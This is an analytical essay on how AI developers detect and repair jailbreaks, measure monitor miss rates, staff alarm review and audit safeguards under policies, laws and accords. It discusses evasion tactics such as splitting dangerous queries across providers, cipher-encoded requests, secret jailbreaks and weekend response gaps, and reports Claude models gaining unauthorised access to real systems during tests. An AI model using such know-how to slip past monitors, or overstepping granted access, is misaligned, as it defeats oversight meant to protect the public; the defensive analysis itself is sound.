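Even a provider with perfect records sees only its own traffic. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a fake Israeli think tank that it traced to Russia. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that the operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia. They used ChatGPT for the social media posts that advertised the think tank's site, but not for the site's articles. The ban removed one of the operation's tools, but much of its work happened outside ChatGPT.

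Suppose an attacker divides 60 dangerous questions equally among four companies, and each company has a 5% chance of catching any one question it receives. A single company that received all 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching the attacker. Each of the four has only about a 54% chance, and a ban at one leaves the attacker's accounts at the other three open. Brown and colleagues consider a harder-to-detect version in which the attacker plans the work and combines the answers with a weaker model on their own computer, so no company sees the purpose of the questions.

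Companies can catch some repeat attackers they would otherwise miss by sharing information. Anthropic says that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped it identify who was behind some of the distillation campaigns. It says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing the names of banned users would be more effective against an individual, but one company's mistake would then shut an innocent person out of all the companies' services.

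The uplift model can also hide this problem. Its baseline is the risk that would exist if the developer did not release its assistant, which realistically includes the risk from assistants that other companies already offer. If three of those would help an attacker just as much, a fourth company can show an uplift close to zero even if its bans don't work at all. Each of the four could make the same argument, and a regulator that assessed them one at a time would approve them all.

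## Repairing safeguards after a breach is detected

A ban stops one attacker but leaves the jailbreak working for everybody else. Repairing the safeguard stops the jailbreak for every user at once, including people the company never noticed. How well repair works therefore depends on how soon the company learns of the jailbreak, how long the fix takes and how quickly somebody finds the next one, not on how easily an attacker can open another account.

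Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard is a good test case because it is a robustness requirement that includes repair. The company first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, without having established that the model needed that much protection.

### Seven criteria

The standard requires Anthropic to show that its measures are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. For Opus 4, that capability was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has to meet seven criteria: threat modelling, defence in depth, red-teaming, rapid remediation, monitoring, rules for trusted users who get weaker safeguards, and documentation of how the other six are met when the model runs on a partner's computers.

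For rapid remediation, Anthropic must find and fix breaches "promptly enough" that the system as a whole doesn't make an attacker meaningfully more able to cause a catastrophe. This is the condition *D* + *R* < *N*, where the deadline depends on the attacker's progress. For monitoring, the company must specify beforehand what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range. Otherwise it could decide after a month of many jailbreaks that the risk had been acceptable.

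Anthropic must meet all seven criteria together, so repairing safeguards quickly doesn't remove the need for a red-team exercise, though it can affect what counts as passing. The red-teaming criterion requires evidence that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from any generally accessible system. In a footnote, Anthropic does not set the number of hours or the pass mark, explaining that a principled threshold will depend partly on how good its monitoring is and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks.

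Suppose testers need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If the company normally closes such a jailbreak within two days, an attacker who does the same work gets very little use from it, and the result might reasonably count as a pass. If repairs take three months, the attacker gets three months of use. Detection and response can therefore reduce how much prevention the company needs, even under a criterion that appears to concern only prevention. The drawback is that Anthropic decides how much its own response counts toward the requirement, and could do so after seeing the red team's results.

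According to the footnote, Anthropic also thinks it may be difficult or impossible to pass the red-team tests if it releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards.

### How much prevention "robust" demands

Anthropic reads the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not safeguards that are 100% effective. It acknowledges that others could reasonably prefer a stricter reading, such as one that requires guarding against every path, even unlikely ones that are much harder to block. It describes its own reading as largely qualitative, because there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk.

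It gives two reasons. First, the policy provides for monitoring and rapid remediation, which implies that the defences may come under challenge. Second, extraordinarily restrictive measures whose burdens outweigh their benefits would not fit the policy's overall aim of "proportional" and "iterative" governance.

The first reason answers the 100% reading well, since a duty to repair breaches would have little purpose if breaches could never happen. However, it doesn't show how weak prevention is allowed to be. A building code can require both fire-resistant walls and sprinklers, and the sprinkler requirement doesn't make flammable walls acceptable. The second reason is weaker because a company can describe almost any shortfall as proportionate.

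The looser reading still sets a checkable target. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company promised to change that. The availability of such jailbreaks can change from one day to the next, so the speed of repair directly affects whether the company meets the target.

### From one jailbreak to a retrained classifier

Anthropic's repair method comes from the 2024 work of Peng and colleagues. With Anthropic's own sources of jailbreaks added, it has five steps.

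1. Find a jailbreak. A tester reports it for a reward, a hired intelligence firm sees it on a forum or black market, or an offline monitor flags it in logged conversations.
2. Generate variants. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes many new prompts that use the same strategy to make other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on those variants, mixed with harmless prompts.
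4. Evaluate the new classifier, both on attacks and on legitimate requests.
5. Deploy it.

The second step, generating variants, makes a large difference because a classifier that sees only one example may learn its wording instead of the trick behind it. In tests that gave the defender one example of each type of jailbreak, about 12% of attacks succeeded against the best method without generated variants, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 generation attempts per type. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped. Attack success was roughly 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as capability increased.

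Peng and colleagues tested repairs against six types of jailbreak on three language models. Retraining the input filter after one example of each type cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. In one alteration, an attacker who had been hiding requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher switched to Morse code.

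The second factor is the better guide to real use, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will change it. Even that factor may overstate how well the repair works, because the researchers chose the alterations themselves, whereas a real attacker would choose whatever got past the repaired filter. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how a company repairs its filters might design attacks to exploit the procedure. For example, someone could report a jailbreak disguised as ordinary chemistry homework, so that a filter trained on its variants starts to block students.

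### Testing the repair process

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its early classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained on variants generated from the earlier half, and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If the halves were equal in size, the number of successful prompts fell from about 880 to about 42.

Dividing the attacks by date was sensible, because a random division would have let the classifier train on attacks made after some of those in the test, which no real repair could do. But both halves came from the same body of red-teaming, so they probably share many methods. The red-teamers also wrote the second half against the old classifier, since the retrained one did not yet exist. The test is therefore good evidence that a repair blocks known attacks and close variants, but much weaker evidence of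 how long the repaired classifier would withstand new attacks.

The repair also made the classifier refuse more harmless questions. On GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are unusually close to what the classifier is meant to detect, so ordinary users would see far fewer mistaken refusals. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to more blocking of general biology and believes that training on more harmless advanced biology would probably correct it. Without such a correction, errors could build up over successive repairs. Five repairs that each added 3.6 percentage points would raise the false positive rate on these questions from 17.9% to about 36%.

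A company can make any repair look effective by blocking more requests of every kind, so an attack success rate means little without the false positive rate. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by setting the retrained filter's threshold so that the refusal rate stayed the same.

Creating the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took 1–2 hours, but deploying it could add days. Suppose nobody notices a jailbreak for five days, and deployment takes another three. Retraining and evaluation would take up only about 1% of the time the jailbreak is usable. Doing both twice as fast would shorten that time by less than 1%, while noticing the jailbreak a day sooner would shorten it by about an eighth.

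Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1–10 days, but that flaws in the basic design could take weeks or months to fix. How quickly it acts on a jailbreak depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the fix requires and how much the fix would disrupt legitimate users. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that if no patch was ready, it would change the model's prompt to reinforce the safety rules as a stopgap. This is quick, but a jailbreak that overrides the model's training may also override an added instruction.

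### The share of time a jailbreak is available

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10–20% of the time. This figure is a forecast rather than a measurement, based on how hard such jailbreaks had been to find and how quickly the company thought it could notice and fix them.

Let *B* be the time from when a jailbreak first becomes usable until the repair reaches users, and *I* the interval from then until the next jailbreak appears. The share of time that users are exposed is

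exposure = *B* / (*B* + *I*).

If *B* is 2 days and *I* is 14, exposure is 2/16, or 12.5%, which is within Anthropic's range. If *B* is 12 days and *I* is still 14, exposure is 12/26, or 46%.

The repair may take two days in both cases, but in the second, nobody noticed the jailbreak for the first ten days. A company that starts counting when it receives a report would claim 12.5% in both cases, which would be badly wrong for the second. If it had kept the logs, it could run the repaired classifier over stored conversations to find the earliest use of the jailbreak and count from there.

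To keep exposure between 10% and 20%, the gap between jailbreaks must be four to nine times as long as each jailbreak lasts. If the total time from first use to repair is two days, exposure stays in that range when a new public jailbreak appears every 10 to 20 days. If it is ten days, new jailbreaks can appear only every 50 to 100 days. A single design flaw that took two months to fix would alone leave the system exposed for 16% of a year. The forecast is therefore compatible with Anthropic's ordinary repairs if the company notices breaches promptly, but it allows for few slower repairs.

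The formula also covers only one jailbreak at a time. If three independent jailbreaks are each available 12.5% of the time, at least one of them is available 33% of the time.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, it would treat this as somewhat like a universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare. By the same logic, exposure was 100% for the contractors whose exchanges ran without the biological-weapons classifiers for the whole 11 months, but not for the public.

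### What an attacker can do between repairs

In the previous section's example, an attacker needed 60 dangerous answers and asked for three a day, so the project required 20 days of access. The table shows how long two attackers would take if each could use every public jailbreak from the day it appeared. The first starts on the day a jailbreak appears, and the second at a random time.

| Jailbreak available | Exposure | Attacker who needs 20 days of access | Attacker who needs one hour |
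|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 20 days | No wait |
| 12 days, then none for 14 | 46% | 34 days | Waits up to 14 days |
| 2 days, then none for 14 | 12.5% | 146 days | Waits up to 14 days |

Faster repair stretches an attacker's three-week project to almost five months, with nine interruptions. At each interruption, the attacker has to find a new jailbreak and learn to use it, and the company gets another chance to close the account. Many people would give up. An attacker who needs only an hour can wait for the next jailbreak, and the longest possible wait is the same whether repairs take two days or twelve. The company would have to protect against that attacker through prevention, by making jailbreaks rarer.

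The hard case is an attacker who works for months but needs the model only briefly. Anthropic concedes that a non-expert might make a useful plan quickly and then carry it out alone. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from sustained advice.

How much credit repair deserves depends largely on that judgement. One reason to accept it is that a failed experiment raises questions the attacker could not have asked at the start, and by then the jailbreak may have stopped working. But a sufficiently capable model could list the likely failures and their remedies in advance, and an AI agent could collect 60 answers in an afternoon. As models improve, attackers will probably be able to get more of the help they need within a two-day gap.

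Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. It tested this on 24 people with a background in science or engineering but no experience in biology, who had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group's plans were not significantly better than the internet group's, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

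If that result is typical, a day of exposure helps an attacker much less than a day with an unguarded model. But each group had only eight people, and the third group was given an extra day because of technical trouble at the start. The trial also used a single jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks that nobody publishes

The forecast covers only jailbreaks that people can easily find online. Anthropic considers private jailbreaks less likely to lead to harm. An attacker searching alone would have to find one well before the bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists who are also looking. An attacker who buys one risks detection during the purchase and depends on all the seller's other customers keeping it secret.

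Anthropic's bounty, which paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, should make it hard to keep a widely sold jailbreak secret for long. Someone who sold a jailbreak to six people for $5,000 each would earn more than the maximum bounty, but any of the six could then report it and try to claim up to $26,000. The bounty protects much less against a single buyer who outbids it and doesn't want to report the jailbreak. That purchase would take nearly the whole budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, but a well-funded group could easily afford it.

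A secret jailbreak also makes the exposure figure misleading. If an attacker keeps one for 60 days, that attacker's exposure is 100% and the 20-day project succeeds. The company may count no public jailbreaks in those 60 days and report zero exposure.

How often this would happen depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues think monitoring for jailbreaks is especially useful if most people who discover them are benevolent and use methods similar to those of malicious actors. Cunningham and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the methods are similar enough, since outside experts found universal jailbreaks for a version of the classifiers that no bounty participant had beaten. Those experts were working for the defence, but a capable attacker might also find jailbreaks that bounty participants miss.

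In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11. A faster search shortens *B*, but it can still miss the jailbreak an attacker holds. If the automated search finds 80% of the jailbreaks that strong attackers discover, the other 20% remain usable until something else exposes them.

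A repair may also block jailbreaks that the company has never seen. Anthropic found that defending against one category of jailbreak can produce an effective defence against entirely new ones. An attacker with a secret jailbreak therefore can't be sure it will still work next week. This uncertainty hinders projects that need months of help, but not an attacker who uses the jailbreak on the day they find it.

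A company can directly detect a secret jailbreak only if using it leaves suspicious traces in the logs. Offline monitors have an advantage over real-time classifiers in finding these traces because they can use more time and computing power on each conversation. Anthropic also planned to run them on its bounty traffic, where testers try to break the safeguards, to see how well the monitors identify those who succeed.

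### What current policies ask for

Anthropic no longer uses the seven criteria as its rule for future models. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The policy also recommends what every frontier developer should be able to show once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

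The recommendation lets developers rely more on detection than the old standard did. A developer would probably need restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations, along with a strong case that people cannot easily circumvent these measures "reliably, sustainably" by jailbreaking. The "or" means that a developer could in principle rely on detection and action alone. "Sustainably" means much the same as "persistent" did in the ASL-3 standard. A jailbreak that works for two months probably defeats the developer's case, but one that works for two days does not by itself.

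For models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons, Anthropic recommends similar measures, but strong enough that even such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Repair should count for less here because a team with millions of dollars can search for its own jailbreaks and keep them secret, so the developer may not know what to repair until it is too late.

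Anthropic says it found lists of required controls too rigid for future capability levels, and now prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must address. This could make assessments more accurate, since monitoring can be credited according to how well it works. But someone has to judge the argument, and under Anthropic's policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

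The consequences of falling short have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 3 requires delays only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. Otherwise, if repairs became much slower than Anthropic had described, its main duty would be to report the change, generally in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

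The 2025 policies of two of Anthropic's competitors also counted detection as a safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of use and limiting access to trusted customers as separate safeguards against malicious users. Monitoring counted if it could stop people before they had done an unacceptable amount of harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed misuse detection and response protocols, along with safety training, as possible measures, and relied on a safety case to show that the chosen combination was good enough. Like Anthropic's policy, both left the developer to work out how fast a response had to be.

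### A repair in 2026

A larger repair can take weeks, as in a 2026 incident that involved tests of Anthropic's models rather than a public jailbreak. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and announced on August 31 that it had resumed them.

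The repair included a new classifier that monitors for a model trying to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The work took several weeks, longer than the 1–10 days Anthropic had estimated for adjusting an existing classifier, but this was a bigger job. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models' behavior: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

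Because those external evaluations were paused, they created no exposure during the repair. In the formula, *B* ends when the company suspends the service, even if the fix takes another month, so a company that repairs slowly can still keep exposure low by suspending quickly. Anthropic could do this fairly easily with its own tests, but suspending a public assistant would shut out every customer. A company might limit the disruption by withdrawing only the affected capability, such as detailed answers on virology.

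In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would consider costly remedies if public jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected. If it learned of a change that seriously weakened its argument for the safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That deadline suits a gradual decline in the safeguards, but it would come too late to stop somebody already using a jailbreak for the 20-day project.

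The number of repairs a company has completed does not measure how quickly it made them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the systems it uses internally, but that total counts a flaw that stayed open for an hour the same as one that stayed open for a year. To check a forecast such as "1 day out of 5–10", an assessor would need to know when each jailbreak first worked, when the company noticed it, and when the repair reached users.

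## Testing whether detection and response work

A repair log can show how fast a company fixed the jailbreaks it noticed, but it has no entries for the ones it missed. An assessor who wants to give credit for detection also needs to estimate how many jailbreaks the company missed, and has to get most of the evidence from that company.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for judging safeguards against misuse.

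1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. It gathers evidence, such as red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties either collect this evidence or review it.
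4. It plans regular reassessment after release, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it.

Detection and response fit easily into this scheme. Closing an account is an access safeguard, and retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks is a maintenance safeguard. The institute suggests, as an example requirement, that safeguards must stop users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. A company can meet this requirement through prevention or by closing the user's account before the attack is ready. But the institute sets no pass mark, and its steps don't cover the theft of model weights.

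Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, give more detail on what an auditor should look for. They drew 43 requirements from 74 published studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more on components that other companies supply. For monitoring, the developer should define what it tracks, how often it checks, and what change triggers an alert or a new assessment. Logs should let an auditor reconstruct an incident, including the inputs, outputs, alerts, settings and model version. The developer should keep these logs for a set period and protect them from alteration. After a repair, the auditor should test for the same problem again.

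The practitioners' ratings on monitoring and logging were 83% favourable. But about 40% of the 128 practitioners had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only 29 had monitored a deployed system for it. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit. An auditor following it would check that thresholds exist, but it doesn't specify how many attacks a monitor should catch, so the auditor would still have to measure how many the monitor does catch.

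### How many attacks the detector misses

Suppose testers make 300 independent attacks and the detector catches every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. With no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

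The attacks have to be independent for this to work. If the testers took ten jailbreaks and reworded each one thirty times, the detector may have caught all 300 because it recognises those ten. The result is then closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Even a test with 300 independent attacks supports a conclusion only about similar attacks. To make the sample more realistic, an assessor can have the developer freeze the detector, then give testers its documentation and pay them for every attack that gets through. For image detectors, the assessor can use Tramèr's comparison with the best known classifiers to identify an implausible claim before any testing.

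Measuring misses in live traffic is harder. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of those, so it misses one every two days on average. An assessor who reads 10,000 unflagged conversations from a single day has only about a 0.5% chance of finding a missed attack, so finding none is almost no evidence that the detector works. Assessors can learn much more by using test accounts to plant attacks in the traffic and counting how many raise an alarm.

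### What happens to the alarms

In the same million conversations, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds about 1,000 false alarms a day to the 9 or 10 real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real even though the detector's error rates look good.

If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the day's alarms take about 168 hours of work, which would require 21 full-time reviewers. The table shows what happens if the company has five reviewers, who check alarms in random order and never return to those left unchecked the day before. Detector B is a stricter version that raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

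| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Alarms per day | 1,010 | 108 |
| Real cases among them | 9.5 | 8 |
| Alarms that five reviewers check | 240 | 108 |
| Real cases they check | 2.3 | 8 |

The reviewers find more than three times as many real cases with detector B, even though it misses four times as many attacks. Detector A would do better if the reviewers could use its scores to start with the most suspicious conversations, or if another model sorted the alarms first, although that model would also make mistakes. The company should claim credit for the share of attacks that somebody acts on, which for detector A is about 23%, not 95%.

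Reviewers can make mistakes too, and someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one. If detector B flags 80% of attacks and reviewers recognise 90% of those, only 72% of attacks are caught. Planted attacks can also be used to measure how many real attacks reviewers recognise, provided the reviewers can't tell them from ordinary alarms.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of the false alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 harmless conversations would produce one false alarm on average but could easily produce none or three. With 100,000 conversations, the assessor would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 20, which is precise enough to plan staffing. The conversations should come from the service's real mix of users, because a detector for biological weapons will flag microbiologists far more often than people asking for recipes.

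### Whether two layers fail together

Companies often describe their safeguards as layers and multiply the miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, 0.25% of attacks get past both when the misses are independent, but up to 5% do when the layers fail on the same attacks.

Testers can find where a system falls between those figures by running every attack through both layers and counting the attacks that both miss. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks each layer misses 50, and 30 of those are the same attacks. The combined miss rate is 3%, twelve times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. The second layer catches 95% of all attacks but only 40% of those that get past the first.

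Testing each layer separately can't replace testing the combined system. If each of two layers catches 300 attacks out of 300, the assessor can put an upper limit of about 1% on each layer's miss rate, but these results don't justify multiplying the limits to claim 0.01% for the system. Supporting that claim would take about 30,000 attacks on the combined system, with none getting through both layers.

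Layers are more likely to fail together if they use the same language model, were trained on the same examples, or rely on the same logs. An assessor can test for reliance on the same logs directly by interrupting the log feed and checking which monitors stop working and whether anyone notices.

### How slow the slow responses are

The response has to finish before the attacker does, so an average response time can hide the failures that matter. Suppose a company runs 20 drills. In 18 of them staff stop the planted attack in 20 minutes, but one on a public holiday takes 9 hours and one on a Sunday night takes 14. The average is 87 minutes. If an attacker needs two hours, the company appears to respond in time on average, but it was too late in two of the drills.

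A better measure is the share of drills in which the response finishes within the time an attacker needs, reported together with the slowest cases. If 2 of 20 responses are late, the true rate of late responses could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that no more than 5% are late would take 59 drills with no late responses, which is more than one a week for a year. Few companies will run that many, so most will have to add records of real incidents, such as the September alert that OpenAI's staff began reviewing within 18 minutes.

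The drills should be unannounced, because staff who expect one will be at their desks. Each should start with a planted attack and be timed until the attacker's account or agent no longer works, so that the result includes the time before anyone notices the attack and the time between deciding to act and acting. A separate test, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, should measure how quickly a banned attacker can return.

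Drills at random times can test the response to faults that could happen at any hour, but an attacker can choose to strike on a Sunday night. If the company is reliably slow then, it may respond too late to nearly every attack by that attacker, whatever its average over the week. An assessor should therefore schedule extra drills for the hours when the company is likely to be weakest.

### Why a test on one day is not enough

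A model whose weights and settings stay the same will respond to a given attack next month much as it does today, apart from randomness in its answers. But detection and response can get worse without any change to the product, for example if an experienced analyst leaves, a software update stops logs from reaching the monitor, or managers raise the alarm threshold during a busy week.

A good test result can miss this kind of failure. Anthropic handled contractor traffic without its biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months, and a red team attacking the public assistant during that time would not have found this. An auditor who listed every route to the model and asked for classifier records from each one would have had a much better chance.

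Accountants distinguish between checking how controls are designed and checking how they operate in SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls for security and related matters. A Type I report gives an auditor's opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three months to a year, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

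For the overnight review of conversations in the earlier examples, an auditor preparing a Type I report might read the procedure, inspect the software and see the staff rota. For a Type II report, the auditor might also pick 25 nights from the past year and ask for the record of each review. If staff skipped 10% of nights, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If they skipped 2%, or about seven nights, the chance falls to about 40%. Where the software keeps reliable logs, the auditor can check all 365 nights instead of relying on a sample.

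Even a Type II report doesn't show that a control would stop an attacker. The company chooses the controls it describes, within broad criteria, and the auditor mainly checks that they worked as described. A company could promise to review flagged conversations within a week, do so every time, and get a clean report, even though an attacker might need only two days. The report would be good evidence that the reviews took place, but the assessor would still need to plant attacks to find out whether the reviews catch them.

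Some auditors have started to combine SOC 2 examinations with technical tests of AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC that does this and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from demand for it. Quarterly testing is clearly better than a single test, but a detector that breaks the day after a test could stay broken for three months unless somebody checks its logs before the next one.

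A fixed timetable also doesn't account for changes to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing it at planned intervals and after events such as a model update, a robustness failure, a newly reported attack or a change to the safeguards. A company that updates its classifiers every few days would find a full audit each time impractical, but it could rerun a standard set of planted attacks after every update and save the full red-team exercise for larger changes.

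### Audits that laws and agreements require

Illinois is the first US state to require by law outside audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

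The annual audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for doing so. Among other duties, the developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its risk assessments, mitigations and cybersecurity. An auditor can check whether a company runs the monitoring that its framework describes, much as in a Type II report. But if the framework sets no targets for recall or response time, the company could comply while running a weak monitor. The law would be more useful for judging detection if developers put measurable targets in their frameworks, such as a maximum response time in unannounced drills.

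Illinois sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for companies of that size, so the published reports may put more pressure on them.

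Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

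That wording covers operation as well as design, as it should for a control that depends on staff and logs. Its weakness is the word "intended", because a monitor built to catch half of all attacks operates as intended when it misses the other half. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. Two signatories could therefore both report a successful assessment even if one faced a much harder test than the other.

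The accord is voluntary, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on December 3 its signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Those standards will show whether the companies intend to publish anything an outsider could test.

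### Verifying a detector whose details are secret

Anyone with an account can test whether an assistant refuses a dangerous request, but detection is harder to check from outside. A researcher whose account stays open for a month after a successful jailbreak doesn't know whether the company missed it, noticed it and decided to watch, or recognised a harmless test. The company can't safely publish its alarm thresholds and the patterns it looks for, because attackers would use them to avoid detection. People who oppose counting detection can reasonably object that it rewards claims nobody else can check.

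An assessor shouldn't give credit for secrecy. If a detector works only while attackers don't know about it, one leak or one former employee could make it useless. Testers who know how the detector works will measure the protection that remains without secrecy, and the company can treat any protection from secrecy as a bonus. The company still has to tell the testers how the detector works.

A developer can show outside reviewers how its detection and response work in confidence. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers need not share every sensitive detail with every party, and suggests that they give outside reviewers their full justification and possibly publish a redacted version. Owotogbe and colleagues want a written policy on what the auditor may inspect, with a statement of how each restriction limits the conclusions. For instance, an auditor who could see a monitor's design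 without its logs could report that the design seemed sound, but not that anyone had responded to an alarm.

Evaluators embedded inside the company can also watch the controls in use. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all its safety information public, since some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has instead begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six-member team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

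Anthropic's staff may not share customer data with the team, however, which could limit a study of detection. The conversations that set off alarms on the public assistant are customer data, so the evaluators may be unable to read them and judge whether reviewers handled them correctly. Attacks planted from test accounts would avoid this problem because they contain no customer data.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors can get access to monitoring systems, source code and staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will assess monitoring as well as alignment, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and will study whether OpenAI's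 safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

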